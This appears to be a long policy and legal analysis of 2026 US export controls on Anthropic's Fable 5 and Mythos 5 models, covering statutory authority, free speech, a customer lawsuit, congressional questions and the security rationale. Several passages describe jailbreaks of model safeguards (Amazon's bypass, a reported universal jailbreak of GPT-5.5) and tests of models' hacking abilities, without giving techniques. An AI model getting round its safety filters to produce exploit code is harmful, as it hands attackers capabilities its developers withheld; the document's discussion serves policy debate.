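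That sounds like the start of a standard, and OpenAI's figures suggest that GPT-5.6 met it. *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (OpenAI, 2026) reported that the flagship version was competitive with Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, a test of the ability to exploit software flaws, while producing about a third as much text. OpenAI also said that the model had not managed a complete attack on the Chromium or Firefox browsers on its own. No one had published a threshold between those two results, so OpenAI could not have known which would count.

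The company had shown the White House what GPT-5.6 could do before the launch, and it complied with the request under protest. It said that such a process should not become "the long-term default" and that it wanted "a repeatable process for future model releases". About 20 partners had access at first, and the general release followed on July 9.

The procedure resembled the June 2 review, with early government access followed by a jointly agreed list of partners, but the agencies had not yet built that review, so officials were in effect working from a two-page plan. They also described their role inconsistently. According to Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* (2026), Lutnick had wanted to be sure that all the relevant parts of government had "tested and approved" the model, in Axios' paraphrase of its source, while the White House later said that it had neither approved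 nor disapproved OpenAI's decision to release it.

The OpenAI case is evidence against Thierer's view that the administration was retaliating against Anthropic. OpenAI had no supply-chain label and had been cooperating for weeks, yet it too had to hold back a model with similar abilities. However, OpenAI received a request before launch, while Anthropic received an order with criminal penalties after launch. The administration may have been hostile to Anthropic, or it may have issued the order because Anthropic had refused an informal request to withdraw its models, whereas OpenAI had agreed to an informal request. The known facts fit both explanations, and Lutnick's comments in September did little to show which is right. "They've done what we asked. They're back on the right side," he said of Anthropic in an interview quoted in Axios' *Lutnick* (2026). If the government had published a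 standard, a company could meet it without having to be on the government's side.

### The terms that ended the controls

The government lifted the controls as informally as it had imposed them. In his June 26 letter restoring access to Mythos 5 for a list of approved organizations, Lutnick wrote that talks had "yielded significant progress" and that his department had evaluated the "diversion risks", the chance that the model would reach the wrong users. He did not say what the progress was or how an organization got on the list. Anthropic had committed to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases", but Axios noted that Lutnick did not elaborate on that phrase.

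The June 30 letter lifted the license requirement on both models in return for three commitments, which the law firm Spencer Fane sets out in *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). Anthropic promised to look for security risks and deal with them, to cooperate with officials on standards and protocols for both its existing models and later ones, and to tell the government about malicious activity. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the requirement "should circumstances change" or should Anthropic break its commitments.

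Anthropic published a fuller version of what it had offered:

- It will give government testers early access to models that "materially advance the capability frontier" in areas relevant to national security, and to the safeguards around them, with its own engineers on hand.
- It will notify officials of significant jailbreaks and share the new safeguards it builds in response.
- It will pass on its threat intelligence reports before publication and take part in the clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities that the June 2 order created.
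- It will set aside staff and computing power for joint research, and work toward a voluntary security standard for the whole industry.

Most of these terms are sensible, and Anthropic was already following some of them, but their form is a problem. Lawyers at Spencer Fane point out that the June 30 letter has no criteria for reimposing controls, no guarantee of notice, a hearing or an appeal, and no standard for other companies. The phrase "should circumstances change" could cover a new jailbreak, a new war or a new commerce secretary. Anthropic knows more than it did on June 8 about what officials want from it, but it still could not say what would prompt another letter.

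Customers had no part in the talks either. In August, five Democratic senators complained in the *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (U.S. Senate, 2026) that the two sides had "negotiated a resolution outside of public view".

### Critics who wanted more regulation

Many of the people who shared Chilson and Thierer's diagnosis, including Adam Gleave of FAR.AI, come from the other side of the debate over AI regulation. That makes it less likely that the criticism merely reflects Chilson and Thierer's long-standing opposition to AI licensing. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards, warned that replacing clear standards with "ad hoc executive actions" could both end America's lead and let dangerous technology through.

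Shakeel Hashim, writing in Transformer about the spring request, thought the government should be involved in deciding who gets a model like Mythos, rather than leaving the decision to private companies alone. But he objected that the government had no thresholds and no specific authority to block a model, and was "playing it by ear". After the takedown, a supporter of AI oversight made a similar point in Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*, calling export control authority "the fastest and least answerable instrument" the administration had.

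EFF objected on grounds of free expression and equal treatment. It called the administration's approach to AI safety "haphazard at best" and noted that the government had put export controls on one company's models while offering a voluntary review for other companies' models with similar abilities. (EFF wrongly describes the controls as part of an executive order, but the error does not affect the comparison.) It accepted that real cybersecurity risks may justify limited rules.

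Technology executives had the most direct experience, but also a commercial interest in lighter treatment. One told Politico that the result was "a de facto European-style licensing regime", according to The Next Web's *Silicon Valley backed Trump to kill AI regulation* (2026). Paul Lekas of the Software and Information Industry Association, whose members include leading AI companies, said the industry wanted to avoid "an ad hoc process and a one-off license". An adviser to several labs said that they were "walking on eggshells" and feared that pressing the White House for clarity might lead to export controls. If that fear is common, ad hoc regulation also makes companies that depend on officials' goodwill less willing to ask them for rules, a problem the R Street texts did not mention.

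Saif Khan, who advised the Commerce Department on technology under President Biden, told Politico that the Trump administration had dismissed the risks for so long that it had done "no preparatory work" and hired no experts, and so its decisions were "opaque, almost vibes-based". His explanation has nothing to do with Anthropic. Khan served the other party, but his account fits the sequence of events well, because officials faced a serious new capability before they had built any process for dealing with it.

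### How voluntary the review is

The administration has answered these critics by saying that it works with industry and that the review is voluntary. When Politico asked about the executives' complaints, the White House spokesperson Liz Huston listed faster permits for AI infrastructure and the president's efforts against state regulation, but did not address the complaints. A White House official later gave a more relevant reply, saying that the administration was engaging with "many more" industry partners than Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, which had reviewed the draft framework and sent in edits in late July (Fortune, 2026). Such consultation makes the rules less surprising to the companies that take part.

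Thierer had already called the review "not voluntary at all" in the Politico remarks that the R Street Institute excerpted. He was right in one respect, since Anthropic refused officials' request to withdraw its models and received an order within hours. Any lab that receives a polite request from the White House now knows this, and OpenAI's compliance with a request it openly disliked suggests that it understood this too.

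But asking a lab to withhold a model differs from asking it to submit one for testing. On June 12 the agencies were still designing the review set out in the June 2 order, so no company could have refused it, and Anthropic says it had worked with the government for weeks on the approach behind the order. The takedown shows that a lab may face serious consequences for refusing officials who are worried about a particular model. It is weaker evidence that a lab would be punished for skipping the review.

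By December the administration had gone some way toward a common procedure. On December 3 the chairs of Trump's AI task force and the heads of AI companies set deadlines for four goals of an accord with the frontier labs, including an end-of-month deadline for hiring external safety auditors, according to a Semafor report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). The deadlines apply to several companies at once and were announced in advance, but the accord is nonbinding.

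## Whether export control law covers use of a model over the internet

In its June 12 order, the Commerce Department assumed that Anthropic exports a model each time a foreign national uses it. If that assumption is wrong, the department lacked the power to stop most of what the order stopped. No court has ruled on the question, and several lawyers who wrote about it in June thought the department was applying its rules too broadly.

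### The statute, the regulations and the letter

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 is the Commerce Department's main authority over exports of "dual-use" items, meaning civilian goods and know-how that also have military uses. The department's detailed rules under the act, the Export Administration Regulations, cover physical goods, software and "technology", which roughly means the information someone needs to develop, produce or use another item. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, a company must first work out whether its item or activity falls under the regulations, and the legal dispute over Fable 5 is mostly about that step.

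Normally a company looks up its product in a published list of controlled items. Lutnick's letter to Anthropic was an "is informed" letter, which bypasses the list. In Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, the lawyer Brian Egan wrote that the department has used such letters fairly regularly for chips and chipmaking equipment bound for particular customers in China, often before it published a broader rule. But he called the breadth of this order unprecedented. It covered every foreign national in the world, for models that had been under no export restriction the day before.

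Egan, writing before the letter was public, described the power to send such letters as aimed at weapons of mass destruction. Lutnick had cited two other grounds, described in the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One is section 4817(b)(1) of the act, which allows interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power before. The other is section 744.22(b) of the regulations, which lets the bureau require a license when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia.

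The second ground fits the order badly, because the rule concerns a defined set of countries and the letter also covered Canadians and Britons. The government could answer that hostile armies often get sensitive goods through innocent buyers in friendly countries. That would justify checking customers well beyond China and Russia, but it hardly explains why Anthropic's British engineers needed a license. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave the department a factual reason to worry about foreign military intelligence, but it found no precedent for a worldwide license requirement on these grounds.

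According to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5*, Lutnick's letter required Anthropic to get a license to send a model out of the United States, send it from one foreign country to another, transfer it within a foreign country, or release it to a foreign person inside the United States. In each case someone receives the model, but Anthropic's customers never do, because it stays on servers and they only send questions and receive answers.

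### What a foreign user receives

Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, separates three things the government might have wanted to control: the model's weights, the dangerous answers it can give, and any access to the running model.

A model's weights are the billions of numbers it learns in training. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run a private copy without filters or supervision. Sending them abroad is much like sending a secret blueprint, and Rozenshtein considers them the clearest fit for export law. The Biden administration put some model weights on the control list in January 2025 through the AI Diffusion Rule. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, and Mayer Brown says the current policy is not to enforce it.

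Lutnick's letter named the models rather than their weights. Mayer Brown believes this would be the first time the department had treated an AI model itself as controlled technology. (The regulations' definition of technology does include the word "models", but the word has been there since at least 1996 and has nothing to do with AI.)

For example, a Brazilian software engineer who lives in San Francisco on a work visa might ask Fable 5 to find a bug in a payment program. She is a foreign person under the rules. She would not be if she had a green card, because the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Deemed Exports* exempts citizens, permanent residents and certain "protected individuals". If the servers are in the United States, nothing has crossed a border, and the department can call her question an export only under the deemed export rule.

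That rule is narrower than summaries of it suggest. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.13 Export* defines a deemed export as the release of technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States, and it expressly excludes object code. Source code is the form of a program that people write and read, and object code is the form that a computer runs. The rule therefore applies only if Anthropic released technology or source code to the engineer. She has received a paragraph about her own payment program and hasn't seen the model's weights, design or code.

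The bureau's earlier guidance also favors her position. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog cites a 2016 rule in which the bureau explained that technology has not been released to a person who merely could access it, because it has not been revealed to them. The essay calls it "a considerable stretch" to treat a prompt and a reply as a release of the model. If there was no release, the department had no authority over foreign nationals who use the model inside the United States.

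If the engineer instead works at Anthropic and can open the files that contain the weights, that access probably is a release, and a license requirement would be fairly ordinary. The order's legal basis was therefore strongest for Anthropic's foreign staff. Rozenshtein thought applying it to them might be counterproductive, because some of those researchers might be needed to fix the flaw.

If the engineer moves home to São Paulo and keeps using Fable 5, the deemed export rule no longer applies, because the answers now leave the country. But the letter restricted the model, which has not left. The bureau said in advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that giving someone abroad remote access to cloud software is not an export if it transfers no technology or source code. Mayer Brown reports that companies have widely relied on these opinions. The opinions concern much less risky products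 than Fable 5, and an agency can change how it interprets its own rules. But the department would normally be expected to announce and explain such a change, and Lutnick's letter, as Mayer Brown describes it, simply treated remote access as a release.

### Two ways to call an answer an export

The government's best argument rests on the content of the model's answer. Suppose the engineer gets past the filters and Fable 5 writes her a working program for breaking into a bank. Rozenshtein notes that "technology" includes information necessary to develop or use other controlled items, and that tools for cyberattacks can be such items. That answer might then be controlled technology, and Anthropic has undoubtedly released it to her.

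This theory covers only the dangerous answers, and most people were asking for other things. To justify a ban on all foreign use, Rozenshtein says, the department would have to argue that Anthropic's filters were too weak to block the dangerous answers. The legal question then depends on how much the jailbreak unlocked. The theory also doesn't match the letter, in which Lutnick imposed the requirement on the models and, as Mayer Brown points out, did not identify any controlled item that they help people develop or use.

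The other argument concerns distillation, in which someone sends a model an enormous number of questions and trains a rival model on the answers. Anthropic has complained that the Chinese lab DeepSeek and others did this. If enough answers let a competitor rebuild the model's abilities, the department could say that giving access amounts to handing over the model bit by bit. The Harvard essay replies with the example of object code. The deemed export rule leaves object code out even though an expert can, with difficulty, work backward from it to something like the source code, so the mere possibility of reconstruction does not seem to be enough for the rule to apply.

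That reply is good but not decisive, because the bureau wrote the exception for object code into the rule and has never written one for AI models. In practice, distillation also takes a huge number of queries. The risk of distillation could therefore justify limits on heavy or suspicious accounts, but it is a poor reason to stop an engineer from asking about a single bug.

Loveless, in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, gives a broader version of the government's case, in which export controls have always reached intangible technology and a frontier model is exactly the kind of dual-use capability they exist to govern. This is a persuasive account of the law's purpose, but it doesn't establish that Congress or the bureau has defined "export" widely enough to serve that purpose here.

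### The objection that the order exceeded the law

Rozenshtein's position is closer to the critics' than his phrase "facially plausible" suggests. He applied that phrase to the legal framework, which he contrasted with the Pentagon's "legally dubious" attack on Anthropic, so his article is often the most favorable source a defender of the order can cite. But he published it on June 15, when the basis of the order was not yet public, and he also wrote that it was "far from clear" that remote use is an export.

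Others were more doubtful, including export control experts who told Reuters that companies generally deploy AI models through remote access, which the regulations do not control. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) described the order as expanding export law to "the mere usage" of models. Mayer Brown said the department's claim of jurisdiction over both the model and access to it was novel.

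Critics also cite the Remote Access Security Act, which the House passed in January 2026 to bring foreign remote access to controlled technology under export law. Mayer Brown reads the bill as a sign that the bureau lacked this power, because the bill would otherwise be unnecessary. The bill supports that conclusion only slightly, because legislators sometimes pass a bill to remove doubt about a power that an agency may already have, and a vote by one chamber in 2026 is weak evidence of what Congress meant in 2018.

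The regulations exempt software that is already widely disseminated, and the Harvard essay calls this "a plausible out" for Anthropic, which had offered Fable 5 to the general public. But this argument is hard to combine with the critics' main point, that the public received only the model's answers and never the model itself. Anthropic could present the two arguments as alternatives, though the argument that customers received only answers is much stronger.

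The Harvard essay considers whether the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the basis for many US sanctions, would have served the department better. The government has some experience using that law to restrict online access, since sanctions on Russia already cover certain cloud services. However, the law bars controls on "informational materials", and the Treasury office that administers the sanctions has no direct equivalent of an "is informed" letter.

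The department had a less ad hoc option under its own regulations. Mayer Brown suggests that once the bureau had identified which technical features of a model concerned it, it could publish an entry in a holding category for items not yet on the main list. Other developers could then check whether the entry covered their models. The entry would not settle whether remote use is an export, but it would give companies the notice that the R Street scholars said was missing.

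### Dalton's chokepoints

In R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* (2026), Dalton describes the deemed export rule as treating "use" by a foreign national on US soil as an export, and argues that nobody could comply with it. "You cannot geofence a foreign-born engineer sitting in your San Francisco office," he writes. The rule concerns the release of technology or source code, so by accepting the government's reading without comment, he concedes the point on which the order is most open to challenge. The engineer's birthplace is also irrelevant, since a foreign-born engineer with US citizenship or a green card needs no license.

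His main claim, that export controls need physical chokepoints, was also legally out of date long before Fable 5. The Code of Federal Regulations (2014) already defined an export to include any release of controlled software in a foreign country, and it had separate provisions for encryption programs, which scramble data so that outsiders can't read it. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, adds that the rules cover electronic transmissions of non-public technical data.

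Dalton's claim is stronger if he means that such controls work poorly. Sherman (2026), in *Why AI models like Claude Fable and Mythos defy traditional export control*, judges that controls on digital goods have historically fared far worse than controls on physical ones. *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma*, William Reinsch's column for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, lists technologies for which strict American rules encouraged buyers to look elsewhere and other countries to build their own. Reinsch once ran export controls at the Commerce Department. His list includes encryption, but also night vision equipment and communications satellites, so physical goods have had the same trouble.

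Encryption is therefore a counterexample to Dalton, but it does little to support the department's position, because people who use Fable 5 don't get a copy of it, as they would if they downloaded an encryption program. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) makes this distinction, describing what crosses the border as "access to capability rather than possession of technology".

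A hosted model also has a chokepoint that downloaded software lacks, which is the company's servers. Anthropic switched off Fable 5 worldwide within about five hours of receiving the letter, which no maker of a downloadable program could have done. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, makes the related point that developers lose control once they publish a model's weights, though he thinks controls can still work at the right chokepoints. But Anthropic had no way to tell foreign users from American ones, and Dalton is right to raise this problem in his remarks about email addresses and disguised locations. He is also right that an American could have passed answers on to a foreigner, though the same is true of any technical secret that an American is allowed to know.

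Both grounds in Lutnick's letter come from the law on dual-use exports, so the department did not rely on the arms-trade rules or the bank identity checks that Dalton ruled out. The bank rules are at most a useful comparison, because an AI company that had to obey a nationality rule for long would need similar checks.

### The free speech objection

Chilson and Thierer argued in the spring that a general approval rule for AI models would look like a prior restraint, an advance ban on speech. Much the same objection applies to the June 12 order, because it required Anthropic to get a license before its model could answer a foreign national on any subject.

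The fight over encryption offers a partial precedent. In the 1990s the mathematician Daniel Bernstein challenged the rule that he needed a license to publish his encryption code online, and in 1999 a federal appeals panel agreed that the rule was a prior restraint. The full court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, and the government loosened its rules before the court ruled. Hoefer writes that the debates following those lawsuits settled that the government can control intangible code, but they left the constitutional limits on that control less clear.

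Bernstein had written his code himself, but it is harder to say whose speech an AI model's answer is. The government would argue that it was restricting a tool for breaking into computers, not anyone's opinions. The order's breadth weakens that argument, because a license requirement limited to hacking help would look like control of a tool, and this one covered every subject. If a court treated the answers as speech, the department would struggle to defend the order, because the Supreme Court has long required speech licensing schemes to have definite standards and quick access to a judge, and the June 12 letter provided neither.

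### What a court could review

Chilson and Thierer call the order "arbitrary," which is also a legal standard. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law on how federal agencies make decisions, a court can normally strike down an agency's action as arbitrary. Agencies must also usually propose a rule and take public comments before imposing it. Congress exempted export controls from both the court review and the comment process, with narrow exceptions, in *50 U.S.C. § 4821*. Someone who proved that the June 12 order was arbitrary in Chilson and Thierer's sense would therefore still not have won on that ground.

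Because of this exemption, a challenger to the June 12 order would have found it harder to get the administrative record, the file of documents on which officials relied, before a judge. In the Pentagon case, the government had to defend its decision with such a record, and Judge Lin wrote in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) that the "record is slim."

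Plaintiffs can still bring two kinds of claim. They can argue that the department exceeded the powers Congress gave it, though judges set a high bar for this when the usual route to review is closed. They can also argue that the order violated the Constitution, either on free speech grounds or because the government took something away without fair procedure. Burnside, writing for a law firm's clients, thought a constitutional challenge was almost certain.

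### Legion's lawsuit

The lawsuit over the order mainly challenged the department's powers. Legion LegalTech, the customer that sued on June 23, is a San Jose company that makes drafting and case-management tools for attorneys, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). The company asked a federal court in Washington to set the order aside and said it would also seek a temporary block. Anthropic, which was still negotiating with the government, took no part in the suit.

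MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5* (2026) reported that Legion claimed a contractual right to use Fable 5 and argued that the government had exceeded both the Export Control Reform Act and the emergency powers act. Legion also argued that Fable 5 and its answers are informational materials. This last argument had an obvious problem, because the protection for such materials comes from the emergency powers act, which Lutnick had not relied on. The first claim was stronger. Since some of Legion's developers worked in Canada, the case could have tested whether the bureau's old opinions on cloud software still hold.

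No judge reached the question. Legion dropped the suit once Anthropic had restored access abroad, as Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* recounts. Shutzer, one of Legion's lawyers, said the case had been about whether an agency can shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process". (Spencer Fane represented Legion, so its criticism of the June 30 letter came from a firm with a client in the dispute.)

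Legion would have had difficulty continuing its case. In *United States Ordnance, Inc. v. Department of State* (2007), an arms exporter was challenging the State Department's policy of refusing it licenses when the department ended the policy. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit dismissed the appeal as moot, meaning there was no longer a live dispute, and vacated the lower court's judgment. Legion could have replied that Lutnick had kept the right to reimpose the controls, and courts sometimes hear a case when the government might repeat its action. But a small company that has its product back has little reason to pay for that argument. An agency that issues orders by letter can usually withdraw them before a judge rules, so the limits of its power may stay unclear for years.

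### The questions from Congress

The four House members who wrote to Lutnick on June 18 were Democrats Sam Liccardo and Ted Lieu of California and Republicans Jay Obernolte of California and Scott Franklin of Florida, according to the Office of Rep. Sam Liccardo's *Bipartisan Members of Congress Seek Transparency on Frontier AI Export Controls* (2026). In their letter, published by Liccardo's office, they asked him 12 questions and requested answers by June 26. They wanted the factual basis for the military intelligence finding, the technical tests behind it, and the criteria for lifting the controls. They also asked whether other developers had received or would receive similar letters.

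Their most pointed legal question concerned interagency review and public notice, because they read the export law as requiring both before the department can use its power over emerging technology. If they are right, the department may have skipped a step that Congress wrote into that law, and the exemption from the Administrative Procedure Act would not excuse the omission.

Lutnick sent Anthropic his second letter on June 26. Kessler, the head of the bureau, came closest to giving Congress a public answer when he testified in July. He said other departments did not have to review the order, but he was speaking about "is informed" letters in general. According to S&P Global, he contrasted them with license applications, which the State, Defense and Energy departments do review. His account of how the bureau uses such letters is reasonable, but it does not answer the question about public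 notice.

The department kept its reading of the law when it lifted the controls. Lutnick announced on June 30 that Anthropic no longer needed a license for any export of the models, "including deemed export or deemed reexport", according to Fox Business. At the July hearing, Representative Ami Bera asked whether the government could make the next frontier lab come forward voluntarily. Kessler replied that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". Less than three weeks before the hearing, Mayer Brown had noted that the three opinions on cloud software were still on the bureau's website.

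## Whether the security concern justified immediate action

Officials who defended the June 12 order argued that a dangerous model was on sale to the public, that its safeguards had failed, and that its maker would not take it down. They said little about how far export law extends. If all three claims were true, there was a strong case for acting the same day, whatever the order's legal faults.

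### The government's case

Anthropic itself had treated the hacking abilities behind Fable 5 as too dangerous for the public, and only the safeguards kept customers from using them. Two days after the launch, Amazon told officials that its researchers had got past those safeguards.

Officials asked the National Security Agency (NSA) to help review Amazon's finding, and the agency said it believed someone could strip away Fable 5's guardrails, according to *Anthropic Is Still at Odds With the White House Over Claude* (2026). A White House official told Politico that the administration felt it had "proof" (Cai and Haslett, 2026, *Inside the whirlwind 24 hours*; reprinted in full as *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic*, 2026).

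Lawrence gave an even more alarming account for Fox Business, in which Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that unlocked the full cyber abilities of Anthropic's more advanced model.

When a senior official accused Anthropic of "recklessness" to Lawrence, the charge was mainly about the company's reaction to the flaw. David Sacks, by then co-chair of the president's council of science and technology advisers, gave the administration's side on X on June 13. He said that Amodei had refused to fix the flaw or pull the model, according to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken*. Sacks disputed that the jailbreak was simple or minor. He also denied any link to the administration's earlier quarrels with Anthropic, and said the administration wanted Fable 5 back on sale as soon as the company had dealt with the problem. Officials told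 Politico they were baffled, because they had heard Amodei compare the dangers of his company's technology to a nuclear bomb.

The argument for acting immediately is that someone who learns how to get past a model's safeguards can pass the method on within minutes, and switching the model off later does not take back attack code it has already written. Suspending access for a few days would have cost Anthropic some revenue and caused it some embarrassment, while waiting to act might have let criminals into the computer systems of a hospital or a bank. Officials also had a reason to withhold the details, since a public account of the flaw could have helped attackers reproduce it.

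### The calls before the order

Politico described a "frantic 24-hour effort" to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model voluntarily, but the details it reported suggest officials spent less time than that trying to persuade the company. Jassy raised the matter on Thursday. Wiles, Bessent, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and others met to discuss it on Friday morning, and they tried to reach Amodei only after that meeting. A person close to Anthropic said the first request came around noon and Amodei was on the phone within an hour and 15 minutes.

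The letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. On this timeline, officials spent much of the 24 hours talking to Amazon and to one another, and at most about five hours trying to persuade Anthropic. The official who told Axios that talks with the company had gone on for hours "early Friday" may have meant earlier contacts with other staff.

Amodei joined three calls with about half a dozen senior officials in total. He assumed there had been a misunderstanding and argued that a specific bypass was less dangerous than one that removed all the guardrails. He asked for more time and information but did not commit to pulling the model, and Bessent told him he was making a "bad decision". A senior White House official later called the controls "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us". A person close to Anthropic replied that there had been no begging, "or asking", only a 90-minute deadline.

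A person close to the company told The Irish Times much the same (*Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models*, 2026), though this may be the same person speaking to several outlets. Officials also say Anthropic told them Amodei was at a wellness retreat when they first called, a claim the company calls "absolutely false".

Both sides' accounts may be true. Officials could have pleaded with Anthropic to take the model down and also told it to do so within 90 minutes. They let that deadline pass and waited nearly three more hours before sending the letter, which supports their claim that they would have preferred a voluntary withdrawal. Herrera and Nolan describe the demand as a choice between fixing the jailbreak and removing the models, but an afternoon was not long enough for Anthropic to check the finding and build a remedy, so only removal was possible that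 day.

The best evidence for the government's complaint is that Anthropic chose not to take Fable 5 down for the weekend, which it could have done without admitting that the finding was serious. A pause would also have tested whether officials wanted only cooperation, as they said. Anthropic said it was worried about the precedent. It wrote that applying such a standard to every developer would "essentially halt all new model deployments", but a short voluntary pause would not necessarily have set that standard.

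Anthropic may also have had some warning that export controls were possible. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reported the White House's claim that officials had first threatened export controls a couple of weeks earlier, in the dispute over a foreign telecommunications firm's access to Mythos. A source close to Anthropic denied the threat. Even if the White House is right, Anthropic could not have learned from that dispute how officials would treat a jailbreak of Fable 5.

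All this weakens R Street's claim that the order was unexplained. According to Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026), an official told reporters on the evening of June 12 that the Commerce Department had acted because another company claimed to have jailbroken Mythos. Sacks posted his account the next day, and both statements came before *What's Worse Than an "FDA for AI"?* and Dalton's article. Anthropic had heard a reason too, since its first statement mentions "verbal evidence" of a narrow jailbreak. But officials had not given a written finding that Anthropic or anyone else could check. Chilson and Thierer would have been right to call the evidence undisclosed, but calling the order "unexplained" was an overstatement even then.

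### Anthropic's reply

Anthropic said on June 12 that the demonstration it had reviewed revealed only a few minor, already known flaws, which other public models could find without any bypass. The company said it had tested Fable 5's safeguards for thousands of hours with outside groups, including the US government, and no tester had found a universal jailbreak. It added that nothing anyone had disclosed to it gave an attacker help that only a Mythos-class model could provide.

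That statement left out the exploit code that Fable 5 had written for one of the flaws. On June 30 Anthropic reported that all eight other models it had tried, including its own small Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic also said the jailbreak worked only on probably harmless requests that its filters blocked as a precaution, and that the filters still blocked the dangerous ones.

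Katie Moussouris, chief executive of Luta Security, supported Anthropic after reading Amazon's paper at Anthropic's request. Dalton quoted her without naming her. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she wrote that the researchers had tested the models on software with publicly known flaws and on new code in which they had planted flaws. She considered the resulting work routine defense, some of which people had to do by hand. Anthropic chose her as a reader, which is a reason for some caution, but she also sits on a Commerce Department technical advisory committee. Officials called her a "radical Democrat", which did not address what she had said about the paper.

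Testing a model on known and planted flaws is responsible, but it shows only the minimum that a technique can do. An attacker would use the technique on software that nobody had checked. Anthropic's comparison therefore shows that the demonstration was ordinary, but outsiders depend largely on Anthropic's own analysis for the claim that the technique could do nothing worse.

One piece of government evidence supports Anthropic, though it comes through Anthropic. The company says researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". Kessler later pointed to the same center for the government's risk analysis. Strong safeguards can still have a serious flaw, but the center's reported view is hard to reconcile with the idea that Anthropic released the model recklessly.

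An official complained to Axios that Anthropic had known a jailbreak could happen and released the model anyway. The complaint is accurate, and Anthropic had disclosed the risk publicly. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), an analysis from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, notes that Anthropic's documentation for Fable 5 described a jailbreak that the UK AI Security Institute had developed within hours. Anthropic says the US government explicitly approved the release, which goes further than the earlier account that officials did not object. In both accounts, officials knew the release was coming and did not stop it, so their criticism of the launch is less persuasive than their criticism of Anthropic's conduct on June 12.

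### Whether a flaw can justify a recall

Chilson, Thierer and Dalton are right that every model has flaws, and a government that recalled models for any flaw at all would have to recall them all. But every car has flaws too, and regulators still distinguish faulty brakes from a rattling door. The argument shows that the government needs a threshold of severity, but not that this jailbreak fell below it.

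Two proposals from late June suggest how officials could set a standard for judging jailbreaks. Ben Hayum, who wrote the CNAS analysis, would ask how many kinds of request a jailbreak works on, whether it survives long autonomous tasks, how dangerous the released material is, and how many people can reproduce it. Anthropic would ask how much more a jailbreak lets an attacker do than existing tools, how many offensive tasks it works for, how much effort it takes to turn it into an attack, and how easily someone could obtain it.

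On Anthropic's evidence, Amazon's jailbreak would score low on the first of Anthropic's own tests, because other models could already do the same work. Moussouris's description of manual steps suggests it would also score low on ease. Its breadth is disputed. If the NSA meant that someone could remove the guardrails generally, the jailbreak was far broader than Anthropic says, and Anthropic's comparison with weaker models would no longer be enough to show how dangerous it was.

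In Stratechery's *Anthropic's Safety Superpower*, Ben Thompson gives a different reason to take the government's side seriously. He writes that people who say Mythos isn't powerful enough to justify such drastic action are missing the point, because the next model will be, or the one after that. That is a good reason to build a process for handling jailbreaks before such a model arrives, but it does little to justify recalling a model already on sale, since a recall should depend on what the recalled model can do.

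Hayum's proposal also includes a range of responses, from patching the jailbreak, to checking users' identities, to cutting off public access. After Anthropic declined to withdraw the model, the government went almost directly to the last.

### The comparison with GPT-5.5

Dalton wrote in his R Street Institute article that the same jailbreak technique worked on OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Anthropic made a slightly different claim, that GPT-5.5 could find the flaws without any bypass. Anthropic's version supports Dalton's argument more strongly, because an attacker who can get the same result by simply asking another public model has no reason to jailbreak Fable 5.

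Some of the evidence comes from outside Anthropic. Hayum reports that the UK AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 within six hours of testing in April. OpenAI may have fixed it before June, but a universal jailbreak is more serious than the narrow one Anthropic described. The institute also tested GPT-5.5 on a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, which it estimated would take an expert 20 hours. *Why Washington’s AI Export Control Couldn’t Hold* (Cody, 2026) reports that the model completed the attack in one of ten attempts and that Mythos Preview succeeded more often.

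In the spring, Sacks had argued that GPT-5.5 was about as capable as Mythos and had praised OpenAI for making it widely available, as Dean Ball recalls in his newsletter Hyperdimensional. That makes it harder for Sacks to defend an order that covered only Anthropic's models. Herrera and Nolan write that Jassy, in his warning, told Bessent he was concerned about the cyber abilities of all the frontier models, not only Anthropic's.

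The closest thing to a government answer came from an anonymous administration official, who told Axios that other models were not national security threats because they did not surpass the bar Mythos had set. The position is coherent, and the test results give it some support, because completing an attack once in ten attempts is not the same as doing so regularly. Anthropic also says that Mythos 5 is better than any other model at finding and exploiting flaws.

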